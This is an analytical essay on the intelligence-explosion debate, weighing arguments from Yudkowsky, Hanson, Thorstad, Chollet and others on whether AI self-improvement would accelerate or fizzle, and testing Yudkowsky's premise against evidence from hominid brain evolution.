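Hanson and Christiano concede a great deal to Yudkowsky. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson thought human wages might fall too low to live on, leaving people to rely on income from property. If AI drove technology at a similar pace, the result would meet the looser definition of an intelligence explosion, in which years of advances arrive within months. The three still disagree about whether the change would come abruptly and whether it would happen inside one project.

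In Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an AI can improve its own software or earn money and buy hardware from everyone else. If software and hardware matter equally in the model, the AI should divide its effort equally between them, and its growth stays tied to the wider economy. A single winner is unlikely if developers share or license their algorithms, because anyone can then assemble a leading AI, but the leader may outgrow the rest if developers keep their algorithms secret.

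Fast growth makes secrecy more dangerous, even if the growth is steady. A project six months ahead of an equally fast rival is about 2% larger if both double every 15 years, but 64 times larger if both double every month. Hanson's expectation that no project will outgrow the world therefore depends on improvements spreading between competitors within weeks.

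## The argument that self-improvement runs out

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about where the gains from AI would accumulate, but both expected them to keep compounding. A third view is that k stays below 1, a case Yudkowsky called an intelligence fizzle, in which AI could reach the human level without ever pulling far ahead of it.

### Logarithmic returns

Yudkowsky set out a simple argument for this view in 2013, though he did not accept it. For most interesting problems in computer science, he wrote, equal steps in performance require exponentially more computing power. Suppose, then, that an AI gains an ability of log(w) by putting w units of cognitive work into itself. If it adds this ability to its original work, it gets log(w + log(w)), and it can repeat the step as often as it likes. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the first three results are:

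- ln(100) = 4.605
- ln(100 + 4.605) = 4.650
- ln(100 + 4.650) = 4.651

Each extra unit of ability yields only about a hundredth of a unit more, so reinvestment raises the AI's ability by about 1% in total, and further rounds add almost nothing.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a more able AI can put in hardly any more effort. At an ability of 4.6, it adds 4.6 units of effort to a fixed budget of 100. If the AI instead added each round's effort to the total from all earlier rounds, its ability would reach about 6.5 after a hundred rounds and would never level off, even with the same logarithm. And if each extra unit of ability made the AI 2.7 times as productive, the logarithm would cancel out, and w units of work would give it the capacity to do another w. Logarithmic returns therefore stop the process only if ability, on the scale used, adds little to research.

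In Yudkowsky's scenario for this case, engineers build an AI equal to John von Neumann, but it achieves little because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Chipmakers then stop building new factories because faster chips accomplish hardly more than slower ones. So far, AI developers have instead bought chips in ever larger numbers.

### The burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a much fuller case for doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that AI may approach human intelligence and objects only to the growth that others expect afterwards. The "singularity hypothesis" he disputes is more demanding than some definitions of an intelligence explosion. It requires the general intelligence of self-improving AI to grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. Even if intelligence doubled every two years,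 a thousandfold increase would take 20 years.

Thorstad considers such growth so improbable at the outset that its defenders need many excellent reasons to expect it, and he doesn't count a period of fast growth as one. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

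Defenders who make stronger claims need more proof. The looser definition of an intelligence explosion does not require a thousandfold rise in intelligence, so Thorstad's demand for proof applies most strongly to people who expect growth to continue through many doublings.

### Ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that no one restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from over 40 to less than one. Stricter safety rules may explain some of this, but returns to research have fallen in other fields too. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%.

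His main example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared a technology's growth rate with the research effort behind it, measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Moore's law held fairly steady from 1971 to 2014, but only because research effort rose about 18-fold. Progress per unit of effort therefore halved roughly every ten years.

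Thorstad anticipates the objection that AIs doing research would escape this problem. Human research slows down partly because people must master a large body of knowledge, and he accepts that AI would be better at this. But he argues that easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

A fixed workforce slows down as discoveries get harder to make, but a growing workforce can make up for this, as it did with chips. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. If the chips had done the research, their growing numbers and speed would have needed to double the research effort only about once for every five doublings of the transistor count. Whether better algorithms enlarge the AI workforce fast enough is a separate empirical question.

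Even with a fixed workforce, progress would not necessarily hit a ceiling. In the standard growth model that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, "fizzling out" means only that growth falls below an exponential rate, so doublings continue but take longer and longer.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can improve. If developers made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would run only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects bottlenecks of this kind in software, where algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and in hardware, which requires mines, factories and power plants.

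Yudkowsky addressed similar objections in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50-fold, since their experiments would still take time. Even so, 50 years of progress would fit into one. He added that intelligent agents work around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy did not stop growing when some input ran short. This is true of the economy over centuries, but it does not show that an AI could work around a shortage of chips within months.

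Physical limits are more certain than bottlenecks but less useful for predicting when self-improvement will run out. Thorstad points out that transistors are approaching the size of atoms, that packing them more tightly produces more heat, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. These limits make it harder to keep shrinking transistors, but they don't stop anyone from making more chips or writing better algorithms. Yudkowsky conceded that growth must eventually run out of matter and usable energy, but he called it the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy to conclude from this that we are safe, since a supernova's heat is also finite and a fireproof suit is no protection against it.

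### Performance and compute

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a survey which found that exponential growth in compute improved performance only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If this pattern holds, even exponential growth in intelligence would require compute to grow faster than exponentially.

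Whether progress appears to slow can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic: a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points to a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning against a fixed opponent. Neither scale directly measures how much better a system would be at AI research, which is what matters for k.

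Thorstad challenged his opponents to produce a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and one now exists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. But developers were adding people and compute throughout that period, so the trend does not show how far an AI could improve itself on a fixed stock of chips.

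### Turing's computer and Bostrom's curve

Thorstad then turns to the positive arguments for sustained growth. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to invent a computer when the average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns hold up over many rounds. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing machines. Both criticisms are sound, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

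Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system smarter, might stay low. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but modest. For example, an AI could learn from the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge and has benefited from it only to a limited extent. He thinks other reasons, such as the chance that a single software insight produces superintelligence, restate the hope without adding evidence.

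Thorstad's sharpest criticism is that Bostrom misapplies Moore's law by treating the human effort behind it as roughly constant. Bloom and his co-authors found that chip research needed an 18-fold increase in effort. Bostrom supposed that AI systems would double in capacity every 18 months without such an increase, which implies that each further unit of capacity gets easier to add. Once the AI supplies the effort itself, its intelligence under the equation becomes infinite at a definite date.

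This corrects the history but weakens the conclusion less than Thorstad supposes. The 18-fold figure is the rise in effort needed for each doubling, whereas Bostrom's equation uses the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the same 43 years, so the effort needed to add each transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence were proportional to transistor counts, Bostrom's curve would still rise faster than exponentially. Thorstad's rebuttal therefore depends mainly on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

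### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, questioned whether a mind can improve much on its own. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence is situational, meaning that it depends on a body, an environment, a culture and tools. A clever person raised alone in the jungle, he wrote, would be "but a hairless ape". He also argued that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. It took a whole civilisation to get close to building superhuman AI, so he saw no reason why one such AI should be able to build a better one by itself.

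Yudkowsky answered that people vary too little in intelligence to show what larger differences could do. All humans have brains of nearly the same size and design, and the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee would not have shown that humans could never reach the Moon. He accepted that every mind needs some experience but saw no proof that it needs a great deal. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. This example shows that a machine can do without human culture when feedback is instant and free, as in a board game. Feedback in AI research is slower and more expensive because someone has to run the experiments.

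Chollet's other main argument was that science already improves itself and has not exploded. Scientific discoveries produce computers and the internet, which speed up science, yet he saw only linear progress. In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he cited work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of past discoveries. The ratings show roughly flat progress across physics, biology and medicine, while the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Chollet blamed "exponential friction", in which researchers spend more time coordinating, newcomers have more to learn, and the remaining experiments cost more. He called this an intuition and said he was not trying to prove anything.

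Some of this friction applies only to people, since developers can copy a trained AI instead of teaching a newcomer. But AI systems may create friction of their own. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more agents and compute will bring more loss and repetition, so AI will become central to its own development without runaway self-improvement.

Chollet also suggested in the interview that society adjusts its spending on science to maintain the pace of progress it expects. If he is right, the flat curve reflects what people choose to spend and is little evidence of what a much larger effort would achieve. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had not sped up recently, but he blamed human bureaucracy without offering evidence.

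Chollet has since proposed a lower ceiling. Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes a later post in which Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where further work changes little once the ball is nearly spherical. According to Towell, Chollet means how efficiently a mind turns experience into general understanding, and he thinks humans are already close to the limit. On this view, machines would still be faster and have better memories, but people can get much of that benefit from computers and notebooks. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but does not let anyone consider them all at once, as predicting a protein's shape may require.

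Towell accepted one piece of evidence for Chollet's view, that people outscored AI on ARC, a set of visual puzzles Chollet designed to test learning from few examples. AI has since closed this gap on the original version. People score about 85%, according to Towell, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a verified 97.5% for that model. The score does not refute Chollet, because the model had far more training data than any person. But even if learning efficiency is bounded, what Ord calls a labour explosion would still be possible.

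### High ceilings and low ones

Physical limits, and any upper bound on learning efficiency, would eventually end growth, but they would end it early only if the ceiling were close to the human level. Suppose that an AI starts at the human level and follows a logistic curve, which begins almost exponentially and flattens towards a ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, the AI reaches 500 times that level in about ten of its initial doubling times, compared with about nine without a ceiling. If the ceiling is only twice the starting level, its growth slows from the outset and it never quite doubles.

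Depleted ideas, bottlenecks and friction are better reasons than physical limits to expect self-improvement to end early, because they can take effect long before those limits are reached. They are also matters of degree, and the balance between them and the boost that each improvement gives to research can change over time. Cunningham and colleagues note that growth might accelerate for a while and then slow down.

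AI researchers disagree about this balance. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company researchers know more about unpublished results, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' prospects. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the writer Ramez Naam, estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That estimate applies to current AI and leaves open how high the ceiling might be.

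## What hominid evolution shows about the cost of greater intelligence

How soon self-improvement runs out depends on how steeply the cost of each further gain rises. Hominid fossils offer a test of Yudkowsky's premise that this cost did not rise exponentially on the way to human intelligence. (Hominids here are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line, a group that biologists now usually call hominins.)

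### Fossil dates and brain volumes

Yudkowsky compared the step from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained African hominid that walked upright, to *Homo erectus* with the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. The table gives approximate current figures.

| Group | Earliest known fossils | Typical brain volume | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* | 4.2 million years ago | 450 cm³ | 370–570 cm³ |
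| *Homo erectus* | 2.0 million years ago | 950 cm³ | 550–1,250 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.3 million years ago | 1,350 cm³ | 1,000–1,800 cm³ |

Yudkowsky was right about the dates. The first step took about 2.2 million years and the second about 1.7 million, roughly three-quarters as long. Researchers disagree about which fossils count as the earliest of each group, but later dates of 3.9, 1.8 and 0.2 million years ago give almost the same ratio. If the second step had taken ten times as long as the first, *Homo sapiens* would not appear for another 20 million years.

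He anticipated the objection that three species names are arbitrary markers. The comparison means little unless the two steps brought similar gains in cognition, and whether growth in brain volume sped up or slowed down depends on which *Homo erectus* skulls one uses. With the typical volume of 950 cm³, the doubling time rose from 2.0 million years in the first interval to 3.4 million in the second, so growth slowed down. With the earliest skulls, which held around 650 cm³, the doubling time fell from 4.1 million years to 1.6 million, so growth sped up. The earliest skulls are the better choice, because the dates also mark first appearances, but the result depends heavily on a few fossils.

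Brain volume is also a crude measure of ability. Biologists often divide it by the volume expected for the animal's body size, but *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that this ratio ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the wrong order. A 2026 review, *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, warns against calling any species uniformly more intelligent than another. Yudkowsky looked at throat shapes, stone tools and campfires as well as brain volumes. He thought they showed steady or moderately accelerating progress, though he admitted he was being vague about the details.

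### Elapsed time and selection effort

The time a trait took to evolve measures the selection effort behind it only if the rate of that effort stayed constant. Selection effort is the total amount of natural selection acting on a trait. It is greater when selection is stronger, because better variants have a larger advantage; when the population is bigger, because more new variants arise; and when there are more generations, because those variants have longer to spread.

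Yudkowsky used two standard formulas to show how these quantities interact. If a new mutation gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring than average, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, and in a population of N it needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 therefore has a 6% chance of spreading this way and takes 875 generations. That is about 20,000 years at 23 years per generation, the figure González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) use for human females in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* About 84 such mutations could have spread one after another in the 1.7 million years between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, and many more could have spread if they overlapped.

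Selection on intelligence probably became stronger over this period. Yudkowsky observed that a contest between two humans is much more likely to be decided by intelligence than a contest between two scorpions, and the more hominids did with their brains, the more their success would have depended on them. The population may have grown too, since *Homo erectus* spread from Africa across Asia. Yudkowsky considered whether selection on brains had been a thousand times stronger since *Homo erectus*. If so, the last step might have required as much selection as all the earlier evolution of brains, and greater intelligence would have become much harder to evolve even though that step took little time.

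Part of his answer was that evolution has to make some changes in sequence. If one mutation helps only alongside another, it cannot spread until the other is common, however strong the selection. This would explain why the human brain still looks much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, even if selection on it was intense. But if some of the extra selection was wasted this way, each gain did require more selection, for a reason that has little to do with how hard intelligence is to improve.

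His other answer was that natural selection cannot use very small advantages. A mutation with half the advantage takes twice as long to spread and has half the chance of spreading at all. If the benefit of each further improvement had fallen steeply, hominid evolution would have almost stopped. Yudkowsky had read claims that human genetic change had sped up a hundredfold since agriculture began, but he argued that even this would not allow for a steep fall in the benefit of each mutation.

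As Yudkowsky recognised, this argument sets a minimum for how much each mutation helped its carriers to reproduce, but not for how much it improved their thinking. If hominids preferred the cleverest available mate, for example, a tiny difference in intelligence could give a large reproductive advantage. The formulas also describe single new mutations, whereas brain size depends on many genetic variants. Selection can change such a trait by making many variants slightly more common, even if none has a large effect or spreads to everybody.

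### Size, wiring and energy

Human brains are about three times the size of *Australopithecus* brains and, by Yudkowsky's figure, about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky argued that most of the gain in intelligence came from better neural organisation. He reasoned that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so humans would have evolved much sooner if a larger *Australopithecus* brain had been enough. The magazine feature *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* reports that the anthropologist Ralph Holloway similarly thinks reorganisation mattered at least as much as growth.

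Judged by its cell counts, however, the human brain looks ordinary for its size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, compares how the number of neurons rises with brain mass in different mammals. It reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. The share of neurons in its cerebral cortex is also typical of a primate. Only the total is remarkable, at about 86 billion compared with 30 billion in a gorilla, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher intelligence* attributes the enlargement mainly to changes in a few regulators of gene activity, which extended the fast growth of the foetal brain into infancy.

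These findings suggest that evolution could easily add brain tissue once having more of it was an advantage. They do not rule out important changes in wiring, since two brains with the same number of cells can be wired differently. Fossils cannot show whether such changes occurred, because a skull preserves the brain's volume and faint traces of its surface but none of its circuits. If Yudkowsky was right that organisation mattered most, the fossil record contains little direct evidence about the improvements his argument concerns.

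Even if evolution could easily find a better brain design, the energy needed to run it could stop brains from growing. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. A gorilla has to eat for about eight hours a day to meet the energy needs of its brain and body, and Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues think that energy limits how many neurons other primates can have. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) describes how children's brains take so much energy that their bodies grow slowly, which leaves them small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer than young apes.

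Yudkowsky argued from the brain's energy use that hominids were still getting good returns on thinking. Suppose a mutation allowed a brain to do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain that thought just as well and left more energy for everything else. Hominid brains grew instead, so the benefits of additional brain tissue must have outweighed the energy it used.

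However, the energy needed for a larger brain may have become easier to obtain. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* dates the first use of fire by *Homo erectus* to about 1.5 million years ago and notes that cooked food yields more calories than raw food. Hominids with a richer diet could have supported larger brains even if each extra gram of brain tissue brought less benefit than the one before. Brain growth therefore shows that the returns were worthwhile, but doesn't show that they stayed constant as brains grew.

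Yudkowsky also objected to the idea that each equal gain in intelligence requires a doubling of hardware. He pointed out that brain size roughly tripled from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*, rather than growing a hundredfold, while evolution also had millions of years to improve the algorithms that brains ran. This counts against theories that demand enormous hardware for a human mind. But a tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so it would refute the doubling idea only if the hominid gain in intelligence amounted to many more than 1.6 equal steps, and no one has a unit for measuring those steps.

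The most recent fossils fit less well with continued brain growth. *Homo sapiens* brains were largest in the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, and have since shrunk somewhat. Yudkowsky acknowledged that selection for larger brains had not been strong recently. The size of the birth canal might explain this, but Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and some people are born with larger-than-average heads without harming their mothers. He thought it plausible that either the reproductive benefit of further intelligence or the benefit of adding neurons had levelled off, though neither would mean that people had become less intelligent.

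### Signs of steeply diminishing returns

Yudkowsky argued that if returns had diminished sharply, humans should have close competitors. If complex grammar had been far harder to evolve than simple two-word speech, chimpanzees should have had time to acquire simple speech while our ancestors were evolving grammar. Many species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of all the others, but only one species alive today dominates by intelligence. He took this as evidence against steeply diminishing returns.

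However, humans had close competitors until recently. In measurements compiled by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, Neanderthals at Sima de los Huesos in Spain had brains averaging 1,241 cm³ about 400,000 years ago, and some Neanderthals of the last 100,000 years reached 1,600 to 1,700 cm³. Very large brains therefore evolved in at least two lineages, much as Yudkowsky expected if returns were diminishing. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, perhaps as much because of competition with *Homo sapiens* as because of any original difference in ability. Chimpanzees remain far behind, but they may never have faced the same selection.

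A rough calculation, which comes from neither Yudkowsky nor the biologists, compares the hominid period with the whole history of brains. Suppose that selection had worked on nervous systems at a constant rate since they arose about 600 million years ago, and that ability grew as the logarithm of all the effort so far. The last 4 million years would have added

ln(604/600) ≈ 0.007.

Each doubling of total effort adds ln(2), or about 0.69. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* would then have added only a hundredth as much as the preceding 300 million years. That seems far too little for a step that led from simple stone tools to science, so either the logarithmic relationship is wrong or the effort was not constant.

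Like the logarithm, proportional and quadratic growth predict far too small a rise in hominid ability. If ability were proportional to total effort, it would have risen by 4/600, or 0.7%, in the last 4 million years. If it grew with the square of effort, the rise would be 1.3%. For ability to triple in that time, as brain volume did, it would have to grow with roughly the 165th power of effort. The calculation therefore does not show that assuming diminishing returns was the mistake. More plausibly, selection, ecology or culture changed in hominids, so that far more effort went into intelligence or the same effort achieved more.

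Logarithmic returns fit again if effort can vary. If selection on intelligence became 150 times stronger 4 million years ago, the hominid period contained as much effort as the previous 600 million years and would have added ln(2), or about 0.69. Starting the count later has a similar effect. Much of the early evolution of nervous systems went into movement and the senses, so one might count only the effort since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, roughly 7 million years ago. The last 4 million years would then add ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

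### How selection on hominid brains changed

The most thorough study of how hominid brains grew supports half of Yudkowsky's case and weakens the other half. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) used 285 brain volumes from about 7 million years of fossils to test whether brains grew gradually within each species or jumped when new species appeared. Because scientists disagree about the dates, species labels and family relationships of many fossils, the team ran each statistical model 1,000 times with different plausible assumptions about them.

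After accounting for body size, Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew over time within species. Differences in brain size between species followed body mass, with no separate trend over time. Growth within species was faster in later lineages such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens* than in early ones such as *Australopithecus africanus*. If greater intelligence had become steeply harder to evolve, this growth should have slowed, so the acceleration is evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The main weakness is that 184 of the 285 specimens had no body-size estimate of their own, so the team assigned them values from the range for their species. The findings held when the team filled these gaps another way.

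Püschel and colleagues conclude from the same results that no single constant pressure drove hominid brain growth and that the strength of selection differed between species and periods. They consider the acceleration consistent with feedback between larger brains and social life, culture, technology or language. If such feedback existed, selection grew stronger as hominids became more intelligent, so faster brain growth need not mean that improvements were getting easier.

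Two small-brained species show that selection did not favour larger brains everywhere. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until at least 60,000 years ago with a brain of just over 400 cm³, no larger than an *Australopithecus* brain. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, when early *Homo sapiens* already existed, with a brain of roughly 465 to 610 cm³. Excavators found stone tools in the same deposits as *Homo floresiensis*, which is another reason not to treat brain volume as a measure of ability. Püschel and colleagues tested whether these two species followed a different pattern from the rest, and their overall result did not change.

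Whether selection pressure stayed constant also depends on what drove brain growth. Finding food does not automatically become harder as hominids become cleverer, but outwitting other hominids does, because the rivals improve too. If social competition drove brain growth, each gain in intelligence would have strengthened selection for the next. Natural selection would then have had some of the feedback that Yudkowsky, in his folding-in argument, attributes only to self-improving AI.

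*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) tested these explanations with a mathematical model. In the model, a female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows. Her brain lets her learn skills for getting food alone, with a partner, against a rival, or with a partner against another pair. Using measurements of how much energy human tissue needs, the study searched for the mix of these four challenges under which brains and bodies evolve to the sizes of six *Homo* species.

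The mix of challenges that best matched *Homo sapiens* was 60% faced alone, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. Cooperation made brains smaller because each partner could rely on the other's skills. Arms races either did not produce a stable large brain size or made food so hard to get that further brain growth was no longer worthwhile. These results favour ecology over social rivalry as the explanation, but evidence from other animals is mixed. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found consistent links between diet and brain size in primates, along with some support for social causes. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges* also compared primates, and found that the distance a species travels each day predicts overall brain size better than its population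 density does.

In every version of the model that matched a *Homo* species, learning had diminishing returns: each additional skill improved a hominid's ability to get food by less than the one before. Human-sized brains evolved only when these returns fell slowly, which González-Forero and Gardner suggest culture may have made possible. However, these are returns on learning during one lifetime, not on evolution's search for a better brain.

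González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, later questioned whether selection acted on brain size at all. In this version of the model, selection favours only a larger number of mature egg follicles, which makes females more fertile. Brains evolve to be larger because the way the body develops ties brain size to fertility later in life. If this is what happened, larger brains were a by-product, and the length of an interval mainly reflects selection for fertility. An earlier study had concluded that selection on brain size must have driven the growth, but only by assuming that selection on other traits did not matter.

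The by-product theory depends on assumptions of its own, and its model shows only that brains could have grown without direct selection, not that they did. González-Forero gave every individual the same chance of survival, so in the model intelligence can affect fertility but cannot help a hominid stay alive. When González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the model with fossils in 2025, it matched the final sizes of the *Homo* species much better than the paths by which they evolved. At their illustrative rate of 11,500 years per step, modelled Neanderthals reach full brain size within about 1.1 million years of a *Homo habilis*-like ancestor, much sooner than the fossils indicate. The modelled brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and nearly a kilogram before settling.

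### What two intervals can settle

Two intervals give only three points, and if nobody has measured the effort or the ability, a curve with increasing, constant or diminishing returns can pass through them. The following table shows how much selection effort the second step would have required, relative to the first, under different assumptions. It uses intervals of 2.2 and 1.7 million years and calculates effort as an interval's length times the average effort per year.

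| Effort per year in the second interval | Cost per unit of gain if both steps were equally large | Cost per unit of gain if the second step was twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the first | 0.8 times | 0.4 times |
| 3 times as high | 2.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 times as high | 7.7 times | 3.9 times |

Only the first row supports Yudkowsky's reading without further argument. He conceded that selection on intelligence had almost certainly risen, which moves the estimate down the table, but a larger second gain would move it to the right. If the second of two equal gains took ten times as much total effort as the first, effort per year would have had to rise about 13-fold. Selection four times as strong in a population three times as large would come close, and no one has measured selection strength or population size precisely enough to rule that out.

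The fossils therefore give no sign that the selection needed for each comparable gain in intelligence rose exponentially between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens*, and the faster growth of later brains makes a very steep rise less plausible. But the fossil evidence is much too weak to rule out a moderate rise, in which each gain needed two or three times as much selection as the last.

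## Whether the evolutionary record applies to machines

Even if evolution needed about the same amount of selection for each gain in intelligence on the way to humans, AI developers may find each further gain harder than the last. Humans may owe their lead over other apes mainly to shared knowledge, which AI already draws on. Natural selection may have missed easy gains that developers would have taken. Human intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck, and engineers search for better designs differently from natural selection.

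### Cumulative culture and one-time gains

No single human brain worked out how to put people on the Moon. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans succeed mainly through cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died of malnutrition in the Australian interior in 1861, close to Aboriginal people who lived there comfortably. The explorers' brains were as good as their neighbours', but they ate nardoo, a local fern, without knowing how to prepare it safely.

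Experiments with children and apes support the same conclusion. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees succeeded about 68% of the time. On social tasks, such as copying a solution that someone had just shown them, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about half as often. The demonstrators were human, which may have favoured the children. The study also cannot show how much of the wider gap between adults comes from culture and how much from later brain development.

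Culture may have enlarged the brain as well. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, modelled the idea that brains grew to store and manage learned information. A larger brain can hold more know-how, and more know-how makes a larger brain worth the energy it uses. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) names this feedback as one of the two main explanations for the brain's rapid growth, the other being competition to outwit fellow hominids. In support of the cultural explanation, *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) cites studies in which primates with larger brains also learn more from one another and innovate more, though these correlations do not show which came first. Henrich added that the feedback is hard to start, because large brains are useful only when there is much to learn, and there is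 little to learn until large brains exist.

Yudkowsky saw that the size of the human population and the invention of writing could undermine his argument. If they are the reason people could build nuclear weapons, better brains explain less of that achievement. A species can also start accumulating knowledge only once. An AI trained on human knowledge might therefore gain far less from a better design than our ancestors gained from better brains.

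Yudkowsky worked through the objection as an imaginary debate. One side argues that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years, so culture cannot be the whole explanation. Humans may also be only 1% of the way over the threshold, since they cannot pass on a complete skill or duplicate Einstein a thousand times. The other side replies that going from no accumulation to 1% might multiply a society's achievements more than going from 1% to 99%. In that case, he asked, why did the printing press seem to bring larger gains than speech or writing had?

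General thinking might be another gain that a species can make only once. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) supposes that a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable, which would leave no room for superintelligence. The idea resembles the universality of computers, the principle that even a simple machine with enough time and memory can simulate any other. Yudkowsky found the idea weak because someone who cannot grasp linear algebra could, given endless time and paper, simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

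Yudkowsky was willing to believe that hominids had crossed some large thresholds but was "extremely skeptical" that none remained. People still cannot rewrite their own code, for example, or expand onto new hardware. These limits make further gains plausible but don't show how large they would be. He also admitted that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is therefore a poor guide to what the next improvement in AI would bring. Language models have had much of humanity's written knowledge from the start, so a better model gains only by using that knowledge better or adding to it.

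### What natural selection favoured in apes

Christiano, who expects AI to improve without sudden jumps, has argued that the jump from apes to humans reflects what natural selection happened to favour. Selection favoured chimpanzees that left more offspring, and making technology or accumulating culture did little to help them do so. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could have gone unused for millions of years. Hominids gained such abilities quickly once these began to help them reproduce. Natural selection does not favour skills for benefits that arrive many generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who benefit little from passing on knowledge even when their group benefits a great deal. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so they should make these improvements one at a time.

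The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He put the probability at roughly 45% that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because evolution did not select for it, 40% that culture is of little use to them without better general and social skills, and 15% that it is too complex for them to acquire. If either of the last two explanations is right, a process that had aimed at culture all along might still have made a sudden jump.

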